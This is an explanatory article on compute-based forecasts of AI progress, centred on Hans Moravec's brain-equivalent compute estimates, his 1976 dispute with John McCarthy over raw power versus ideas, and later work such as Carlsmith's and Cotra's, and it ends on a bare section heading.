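# Compute-based forecasts of AI by people outside the AI risk community

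## The claim about who foresaw AI progress, and how a compute forecast works

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence uses the growth of compute, the amount of calculation that computers can perform, to predict when machines will reach some level of ability. Such forecasts go back to the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the earliest, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made perhaps the best known. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton and several pioneers of deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI) have made related arguments. They expected progress to come mostly from faster computers and bigger models, and they did not expect it to lead to a catastrophe.

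That last fact makes their record relevant to a current dispute about whom to believe. Some writers say that the people who worried about AI also foresaw its rapid progress, and that everyone else should now listen to them more closely.

### The uniqueness claim

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Talk of AI dominated the conference, and he wrote an article for Vox worrying that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from poor people and animals. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, takes that judgment back and writes that he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago "much, much more". Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines transformative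 AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Matthews has since gone to work for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

Some of Matthews's evidence is recent. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from that community, predicted at the end of 2024 what AI would do in 2025, and were very close except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and it is now on track for $650–700 billion. These forecasts covered the next one or two years and were made when fast progress was already obvious. As evidence of earlier foresight, Matthews relies on his memory of who took the idea seriously in 2015, and on the observation that most computer scientists did not expect deep learning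 to succeed, or at least not to scale as far as it has. He calls his new rule of thumb blunt, notes that members of the community disagree a great deal with one another, and cites the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists, as an example of similar speculation going badly wrong.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had made a similar point in his 2023 essay *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*. He wrote that few people had predicted such fast progress, and that many of those who did had also foreseen an existential risk to humanity. The blogger henryaj criticizes Matthews in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, but agrees that Matthews got AI wrong in 2015 and that the people who worried about it were right. However, henryaj asks whether being right did any good, since some of them went on to help build the technology they feared.

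*Risk thinkers* here means people who argued, when they made their forecasts, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The uniqueness claim is that risk thinkers foresaw rapid AI progress when others did not. The claim has three versions, which need quite different evidence.

The exclusive version of the claim is that only risk thinkers foresaw AI progress. One clear counterexample would refute that version, but neither Matthews nor Ngo asserts it. Ngo's "many" is consistent with others having foreseen the progress too.

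The comparative version holds that risk thinkers foresaw AI progress more often than mainstream experts did. Because this claim is about rates, a handful of counterexamples does little to weaken it. It is also easy to confuse with a claim about who most of the people who got it right were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 risk thinkers foresaw the progress and 200 of 10,000 other AI researchers did. The risk thinkers did far better, at 60% against 2%, but 200 of the 260 people who foresaw it were not risk thinkers. Matthews is comparing how often each group was right, while Ngo's remark is about which people made up the group that was right, and either could be true without the other.

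The evidential version holds that risk thinkers deserve trust about the danger because they foresaw the progress. This requires a link between the two beliefs, such as the same reasoning having produced both. If someone with no fear of AI foresaw the same progress from the same trends, then foresight alone is weak evidence about danger. Matthews accepts this version only in part. He says his mistake in 2015 was not a failure to adopt the risk community's exact view of the dangers, and he still doubts its wilder predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year. But he now listens to them, where he would once have dismissed them outright.

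### From hardware to a date

Most of these forecasts share one structure. The forecaster estimates brain-equivalent compute, the computer speed needed to do what a human brain does. He then extends the trend in price-performance, the amount of compute a fixed sum of money buys, to find the year in which that speed becomes affordable. Finally, he assumes that AI abilities improve in step with hardware, so that machines will have human-like abilities at about that time. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argues that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, that the brain's processing power can be estimated, and that past trends imply the necessary hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

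Older forecasts measure computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Newer ones count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers in a form resembling scientific notation. The estimates are rough enough that one instruction can be treated as one floating-point operation, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 operations per second.

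The arithmetic is short:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂ (compute needed ÷ compute the budget buys today)

If the brain's work takes 10^15 operations per second and the budget now buys 10^12, the gap is a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. At two years per doubling, closing it takes about twenty years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, an estimate of the brain that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling, or two years, though errors in such estimates are usually larger.

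Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, shows how widely estimates of the brain's compute vary. He consulted more than thirty experts and worked through several methods. One adds up the operations needed to model what neurons and their connections do. Another takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, such as the retina, and scales the machine's compute up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. He found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second is enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Neuroscientists have no consensus, and he warns readers to treat the numbers as tentative. They are all estimates of how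 much compute would be enough with the right software. The minimum could be much lower, since a machine need not work the way a brain does.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is a factor of 10,000, or a little over thirteen doublings. How many years those doublings take depends on how fast price-performance improves.

A compute forecast needs the trend in computing performance per dollar, whereas Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that this number would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has measured performance per dollar directly for AI chips, and its results differ by period. An earlier study found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that do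 most AI work, doubled about every two and a half years. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* reports growth of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. That growth was uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Wait for a tenfold gain | Wait for a 10,000-fold gain |
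|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moore in 1965, components per chip | 3 years | 13 years |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023 | 6 years | 23 years |
| 2 years | Moore in 1975, components per chip | 7 years | 27 years |
| 2.5 years | Epoch AI, earlier study of graphics processors | 8 years | 33 years |

So a forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's whole range can move his date by somewhere between thirteen and thirty-three years without leaving it.

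The choice of budget matters just as much but tends to get less attention. Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. At the same price-performance, a budget of $10 million buys 10,000 times as much compute, which brings the date forward by the same thirteen doublings. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have become cheaper. Higher spending explains most of the difference, with training costs growing about 3.5-fold a year. A forecast that assumes a fixed $1,000 budget leaves out this growth in spending.

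A compute forecast also depends on which computation has to become affordable, running a model or training one. Running a model means using the finished system to answer a question or recognise a picture. Training is the one-off computation that produces the finished system, by showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers after each one, and it takes far more operations. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec saw the distinction in 1998. He imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, processing the training data and copying the results into many modest machines. But his headline date concerns the modest machine. An estimate of brain-equivalent compute shows when a computer could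 run a brain-sized program, but not who will pay to create one.

Cotra, whom Matthews praises for her short-range forecasts, rebuilt the method around training in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy known as Bio Anchors. As Karnofsky explains it, she asked when someone could afford to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, where each attempt might take days or months of thought. When he wrote, that would have cost on the order of a million trillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected cheaper compute and larger budgets forward and arrived at a median date of about 2052 for when such training would become affordable. Her version kept the uncertainty of the earlier method and added more. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, finds the analogy between a brain's compute and a training run's "far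 from obvious", and notes that the date shifts by decades depending on whether training is compared with a human lifetime of learning or with the whole of evolution.

### Whether ability follows hardware

These forecasts depend most on the assumption that ability follows hardware, which is also the hardest to check in advance. In a chapter of *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The basic objection is that hardware does nothing without the right software, and Carlsmith's figures support it. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform roughly 10^14 operations per second, well inside the range he thought plausible for a brain, but no one had a program that made it think like a person. Carlsmith himself noted that his estimates do not imply AI as capable as the brain anytime soon.

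Training weakens the objection but does not remove it. It turns compute and data into software that no programmer knows how to write, but Karnofsky says a developer also needs researchers, experiments, and a way to let the system make an enormous number of attempts at the relevant task, which may be prohibitively hard to arrange. He also thinks someone may find a way to build capable AI with far less compute than brute-force training takes, in which case the forecast date will be too late.

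Bio Anchors did err on the late side, mostly because it underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of each operation. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute. But she had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and it turned out to be about 200%. Her main source was a study of how little compute newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier, an easy target for which the big savings had already been made. She had also said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her and Tom Davidson, who later revised the model, to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it grew 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude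 closes in about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. With the measured rates in place of the guesses, the date given by Davidson's version moves from 2043 to 2030. The method held up rather well even though its date did not. Cotra, a risk thinker, foresaw that scaling would work but still expected its results some twenty years too late.

The assumption that ability follows hardware is also ambiguous about whose hardware matters. In an exchange of comments on Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI is set by the typical researcher's computer or by the fastest machine available to any AI researcher. If the typical computer sets it, he observed, a funder could speed the field up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. The answer determines whether a forecaster should watch the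 price of a desktop computer or the largest budget in the field, which can give forecasts decades apart.

### Who counts as outside

Here, an outside forecaster is someone who forecast compute-driven progress in AI without arguing, at the time, that it threatened catastrophe. The definition excludes people who predicted thinking machines on the basis of a new theory of reasoning, even if their predictions were correct. Compute-based forecasters who expected machines to supplant humanity still count if they welcomed the prospect, because they were not warning against it.

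The classification depends on what a person argued when making the forecast, since some people have changed their minds. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes a split among three founders of the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now speak about AI safety much like researchers who have long worried about it, while Yann LeCun remains unconvinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Sorting them by their present opinions would credit the AI risk community with forecasts that Hinton and Bengio made before they shared its concerns. Their forecasts therefore count as outside foresight only if they made them before they began warning about AI.

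## Moravec's argument for raw computing power and McCarthy's reply, 1974–1979

In the early 1970s Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, writing programs that used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. His adviser was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the university's AI laboratory. McCarthy thought the field was moving slowly because it lacked ideas, and that existing computers were fast enough. Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow, and that ideas would come more easily once computers were faster.

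### McCarthy's case for ideas

In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), a memorandum with an earlier version from May 1973, McCarthy wrote that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can. But he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He put the difficulty on a par with designing an artificial animal out of DNA that would have chosen properties and breed true. He believed theory had advanced slowly mostly because researchers had the wrong ideas about method. He wanted them to start with what he called the epistemological problem, roughly what a program has to know about the world and in what form, and to leave the heuristic problem of how to search for answers efficiently until later. The memorandum does not mention the speed of computers.

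McCarthy liked to joke about the scientific talent AI still needed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembers the recipe for success as two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget.

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them. He argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its programmers have not understood the task.

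Moravec's daily work led him to the opposite view. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977) he describes how his vehicle's program took several minutes to process each camera frame, although he had written it to calculate only what it needed. He often had to wait hours, while it processed tens of frames, to tell whether a change had helped. Many other improvements would have slowed the program by a further factor of ten or a hundred, and a single run would then have taken days or weeks. One of them was to take pictures more often than every two feet. It needed almost no new programming and he was nearly certain it would help, but the runs would have taken too long for him to try it.

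### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec first wrote up his argument in 1974, and the full essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec 1976), is dated 12 May 1976. It opens with animals that evolved intelligence separately from humans. Vertebrates and molluscs diverged when their common ancestor was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves, so the brains of octopuses and people evolved independently. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreats to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Birds are another example. In certain learning tests most of them beat all mammals except the higher primates, using brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if evolution arrived at intelligence several times by different routes, then intelligence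 cannot depend on some rare accident, and engineers should be able to reach it too.

Moravec thought the most intelligent animals had large nervous systems in common. He associated near-human behaviour with about a hundred billion neurons, vision that forms images with about a billion, and the quick but stereotyped behaviour of a bee with about a million. His own examples fit this badly, because crows and small octopuses have far fewer than a hundred billion neurons, which suggests that design matters as well as size.

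The essay's best-known passage compares AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. But an aircraft with too little power for its weight barely leaves the ground however good its wings are, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered machines. With enough power, even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers worked out most refinements in aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec claimed that most AI problems already had known brute-force solutions, which rely on large amounts of calculation, and that these were impractical only because computers were too slow. In his view, researchers were therefore spending their careers looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist.

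Moravec used the analogy to make two claims, which McCarthy treated quite differently in his reply. The first is that a machine needs a certain amount of power to match an animal at all. The second is that power helps people discover the right design, because they can build crude versions, compare them and improve them.

### The arithmetic of seeing

To estimate how much computing power was missing, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. His unit was one simple operation, such as picking out edges, applied to a whole million-pixel picture.

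The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million pixels. The part of the brain that processes vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that each image goes through a thousand operations in turn. The eye handles about ten images a second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds to perform one such operation on one image.

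human vision: 1,000 operations per image × 10 images per second = 10,000 operations per second

PDP-10: 1 operation per 160 seconds

shortfall: 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then conceded that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He cut his estimate by a factor of ten for this and rounded down, which left human vision equivalent to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

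Moravec also made an estimate for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits of new information per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 could produce at most about 8.5 million. He called the gap a factor of about a million, though these figures give nearly five million. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, which makes his estimate of 100,000 machines for vision consistent with a million for the whole brain.

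The estimates agree less closely than they seem to. The first assumes that the visual cortex does as much computation for its size as the retina does, which Moravec had no way to test. He also acknowledged how much the answer depends on the programmer. In a slower but more convenient programming language, the job would take ten to a hundred times as many PDP-10s. If someone rewired a computer's components to do only this job, far fewer machines would be needed, and the 1977 version of the essay suggests that one might be enough. So part of the millionfold shortfall in computing power came from using a general-purpose machine.

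### A million small computers

Moravec estimated that the price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer, the LSI-11, with enough memory to bring its power to somewhat below a PDP-10's. He calculated that a million of these would match a brain, at a cost of about a billion dollars. He expected the microprocessor boom to cut prices a hundredfold in the next five years, and the usual tenfold in the five after that, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy what cost a billion in 1976.

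In the 1974 version of his argument, Moravec did not expect to wait for prices to fall so far. He later recalled thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million one-chip computers in about ten years for a few billion dollars. Researchers would develop the programs on the machine as it grew.

Much of the essay is about how to connect many computers, because they would be of little use separately. Moravec adapted a design by the engineer K. E. Batcher for circuits that sort numbers. All the computers send a message at the same moment, each labelled with its destination and a priority. The network sorts the messages by destination, delivers the highest-priority one to each computer, and notifies the senders of undelivered messages. The number of chips needed per computer rises slowly as the system grows, from about four for a thousand computers to about thirteen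 for a million, and a message would cross the largest network in three to six microseconds. Moravec thought that a thousand sufficiently fast processors would be enough, and that nobody would need to build the million-processor version.

Moravec's plans for programming the machine were less detailed, and he called them only partly baked. One was a form of Lisp, the language McCarthy had invented, in which a processor hands parts of a calculation to any free processors. The other was a more conventional language with operations on whole arrays of numbers, spread over many processors. Computers now train neural networks mostly with such array operations. Moravec instead imagined people writing all the programs, with one group of processors picking out features in an image, another working out the geometry of the scene and a third reasoning about it.

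In the last section, titled "Bombast", Moravec asked why so few of his colleagues agreed with him. In AI's early days many researchers had suspected that their computers were too small. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, but the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He thought people had stopped talking about the problem because they saw no way to fix it and feared that funders would decide AI was impractical. He also blamed snobbery. Leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the rest is easy once someone finds the laws, and they looked down on the idea that it might be a matter of engineering and scale. He argued that rocketry would have made no progress if its pioneers had first tried to find universal laws of rocket construction.

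### McCarthy's comments

Moravec thanked McCarthy, among many others, in the essay. Seventeen days after the essay's date, McCarthy filed a page of notes on it, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976).

McCarthy wrote that nothing guaranteed the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. Both claims make the outcome depend on the program. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

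In his notes on the animals, McCarthy rejected any argument that machines should use neural networks because animals do, since evolution can reach only some of the designs open to an engineer, though he added that he might have misread the passage. He wanted evidence that cephalopods communicate with their displays of light, and he called the speculation about a battle of wits between sperm whales and squid "far out". Moravec had written that modern humans were probably not the most individually intelligent animals on the planet, but McCarthy thought they probably were. In the 1977 and 1978 versions, Moravec changed "probably not" to "perhaps not".

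McCarthy also observed that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, perhaps at the stage before sexual reproduction. He drew no conclusion from this. If anything, it supports Moravec's argument, because the later steps from simple animals to intelligent ones would have been comparatively fast.

McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism, but he wrote that its claim of known brute-force solutions to most AI problems "is simply false". He used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, slowly, on a single picture. If a picture needs a thousand operations and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already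 used several times that much computer time on his research.

McCarthy's challenge is a good one, and Moravec had no program that could meet it. A slow computer can run the same program as a fast one and get the same answer later. The only reason not to run the brute-force vision program for two days was that nobody knew what the thousand operations should be. Moravec comes closest to a reply in later versions of the essay, where he describes waiting hours to learn whether a change had helped. Two days is tolerable for one demonstration, but it is far too long for someone who has to try hundreds of variations, each on dozens of pictures, to find out what the program should be.

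Moravec kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions, word for word, in the 1977 version and in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He was more careful in his other 1978 essay, on space and thinking machines, where he granted that a sufficiently powerful computer "must be properly programmed" and that people disagree about how long the programming will take. As evidence that speed helps, he cited a Northwestern University chess program that had recently won one serious game and drawn another against the international master David Levy, though it lost the match. Moravec attributed much of this success to a computer about ten times as fast as earlier chess machines. McCarthy drew the opposite lesson from chess, complaining in 2007 that chess programs substituted calculation for understanding, as if geneticists had begun breeding fruit flies for racing.

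### What later work showed

Carlsmith's example of an image classifier, ResNet-152, gives a rough test of both positions. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, so labelling one picture, which requires 10^10 operations, would take it a little under three hours, well within the two days McCarthy had allowed. Training the classifier, which requires 10^19 operations, would take it more than 300,000 years. On the machine Moravec wanted, a million times as fast, training would take about four months.

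The comparison makes the computers of 1976 look more capable than they were. ResNet-152 only sorts pictures into categories, which is a small part of human vision, and the PDP-10's main memory of about a megabyte was too small to hold the network. Even so, the figures separate the two questions in the men's dispute. Existing computers could perhaps have run a good vision program slowly, as McCarthy said, but nobody could have used them to find that program, at least by the method that eventually worked.

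That method also supports McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976. Even with a computer a billion times faster, someone would still have had to write the vision program in Moravec's Lisp and array language. Having the computer learn its own operations from many examples removed this need, but neither man proposed it in the exchange. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with Moravec, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted but admits to one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules whose abilities people had coded, and had not foreseen neural networks that develop their abilities from data.

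In April 2026 the writer Gwern Branwen published *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which includes a revised list of interview questions by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro. One question on that list is whether McCarthy was simply wrong, or right about theory and wrong about scale. The second answer is closer to the truth but a little too kind to him. McCarthy was right that the field lacked an idea, but he was looking for a theory of how to represent knowledge, preferably in mathematical logic. In 2007 he wrote that Go programs played poorly because they lacked the human ability to split a position into parts and then consider how the parts interact. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players using search and trained neural networks, and nobody had programmed that mechanism into it. McCarthy was more far-sighted about machines that learn like children, from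 reading and experience. He wrote that people had proposed them since the 1940s and that they would work one day.

Moravec was closer to right about what researchers should do next. More computing power did turn out to be on the shortest path, as McCarthy had allowed it might, and it helped by letting people try things, as the flight analogy suggests. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems by hand, before a simple system trained with far more computing power overtook them in early 2021. He later found that Moravec had made the case for computing power in 1976. One researcher's experience proves little alone, but Richard Sutton has generalised the same pattern into a rule he calls the bitter lesson.

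McCarthy's belief that a 1970s computer could think, given the right program, is harder to settle. Nobody has shown that it is impossible, but nobody has come close to writing such a program in the fifty years since. The claim may be more plausible for some abilities than for others. In his memorandum McCarthy called vision mainly separable from the main problem of AI, so when he said that computers were fast enough he was thinking chiefly of reasoning, while Moravec was thinking of a vehicle that had to see. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allows that the view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

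Moravec's predicted dates proved inaccurate. The Apollo-scale project never happened, and by the end of the 1970s he no longer expected one. In 1978 he estimated that matching the computing power of a human brain would take 10,000 supercomputers costing $100 billion in total, which he called "an offer easily refused". He also stopped expecting the microprocessor boom to cut prices a hundredfold and went back to assuming the usual tenfold fall every five years. At that rate, a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million by about the end of the century.

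The faster trend of 1976 had required computing power per dollar to double every year, a thousandfold gain by 1986. According to Moravec's 1998 book, it doubled every two years in the 1970s and every eighteen months in the 1980s, which comes to about a 64-fold gain over the same ten years. He reported in 2004 that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, roughly ten times his 1970s target. However, no one had a program that could make the machines see like a person.

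## Moravec's dated forecasts, 1988–1998, and the dispute over what he predicted

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to buy a supercomputer for AI, let alone mount an Apollo-scale project. He instead made his case in a book, *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988. Ten years later he revised its numbers in the paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and in a second book, *Robot*. Each time he estimated the brain's compute and worked out when a machine that powerful would fall to a given price. His hardware dates are clear, but it is harder to tell when he expected machines to think like people, and in 2021 several people who worry about AI risk disagreed sharply over it.

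### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1976 Moravec estimated the computing power of the visual cortex without knowing what its neurons compute. For *Mind Children* he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job, so he could compare the retina with the programs directly.

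Each of the optic nerve's million fibres signals differences in brightness in its own small patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement there. In his 1998 paper Moravec reckoned that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

His 1988 figure for the retina was the same, but he scaled it up to the brain differently. In *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13 operations per second, 10,000 times the figure for the retina. The neuron counts he gave in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12. To reach 10^13, he needed to assume either that the brain has about a trillion neurons or that brain neurons do more computation than retinal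 ones.

In 1998 Moravec scaled by volume. He put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which raised his estimate to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He later explained that he switched because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The new ratio is rough too. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and at that thickness the ratio holds only if the retina covers about a third of a square centimetre.

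The 1998 total allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to reproduce the combined output of a thousand or so neurons, without copying what each one does. An estimate of the brain's memory gave him some reassurance. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is roughly the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. But the byte per synapse was a guess, so the agreement is weak evidence. Both of his totals lie near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith later found plausible.

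### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec wanted a price trend that went back much further than the silicon chip. According to Huxiu, he spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks using pen and paper, then mechanical calculators and wartime vacuum-tube machines. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale and drew a horizontal line for the human brain. The two lines crossed about forty years ahead.

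In *Mind Children*, Moravec also forecast prices. He wrote that if the trend continued, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach 10 trillion operations per second, enough for a humanlike machine, before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach the same speed by 2030. This implies that the price halves every eighteen months, the pace he reported for the 1980s. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted the forecast in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue about forecasts of this kind. In 2004 Moravec remembered it a little differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

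By 1998 Moravec's target had risen tenfold, which at the old pace should have delayed his date by about five years. The date hardly moved, because computer performance now seemed to be doubling every twelve months. He expected suitable computers in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. A personal computer of 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, so reaching the target required about twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 if performance doubled every year, until 2027 if it doubled every eighteen months, and until 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec wrote that he was assuming the rate at the time would continue, but his date allowed for a slowdown. Gwern, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, found a similar spread in Moravec's graph, where only the steepest extrapolation reached the target by 2020 or 2021 and the others took until the end of the decade.

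Moravec used history to argue that the trend would continue. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres wide, experienced engineers published many reasons why progress would soon stop. Progress sped up instead, because research laboratories already had solutions that manufacturers had not yet needed. Similar articles appeared in 1996 about details of 0.1 micrometres, and he expected them to be wrong for the same reason.

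Moravec also distinguished the first machine that could match a brain from the first that anyone would use to do so. The largest supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he thought their successors a decade later would have more than enough power. But he saw no reason for anyone to tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore based his forecast of humanlike machines on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough.

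### The big freeze

Many long-serving AI researchers thought a forecast of a few decades was absurdly short and preferred a few centuries, because half a century of work had produced machines barely equal to insects. Moravec replied that for most of that time nobody had tried AI on faster computers. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS, which he called the big freeze.

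Falling budgets explain most of why AI researchers' computers got little faster between the mid-1960s and 1990. In the mid-1960s, American defence funding after Sputnik gave AI laboratories the use of $10 million machines. After the Vietnam War they used $1 million machines, then $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Moravec noted that the money available had fallen as fast as the price of computing. The number of researchers had also grown, and each now had a computer about as fast as the one a whole laboratory used to share. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at 1 MIPS, and the field had no reason to buy anything cheaper.

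After that the speed available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs began to read print and recognise speech, and vehicles drove themselves across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Moravec also had something like the demonstration McCarthy had asked him for in 1976. Vision programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene in about an hour at 10 MIPS, so he inferred that about 10,000 MIPS would do the job at a useful speed.

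The freeze in compute weakens the main argument for very distant dates. If AI programs had no more compute in 1990 than in 1960, their slow progress is weak evidence of what more compute would have achieved. Moravec's positive evidence came mostly from chess, the one prominent part of AI that avoided the freeze. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since the 1960s for the publicity. In forty years chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec granted that they had also needed "a handful of good ideas", which people found by trial and error.

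Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue used special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, which would make the two about equal, as they were.

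This check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. One thirtieth is just the efficiency at which his brain's effective computing power would equal Deep Blue's. Deep Blue had about a third of the brain's computing power by the 1988 estimate, and about one three-thousandth by an estimate of 10^16 operations per second. Moravec could have explained either ratio in a similar way by assuming a different efficiency.

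### Big computers that train, small computers that run

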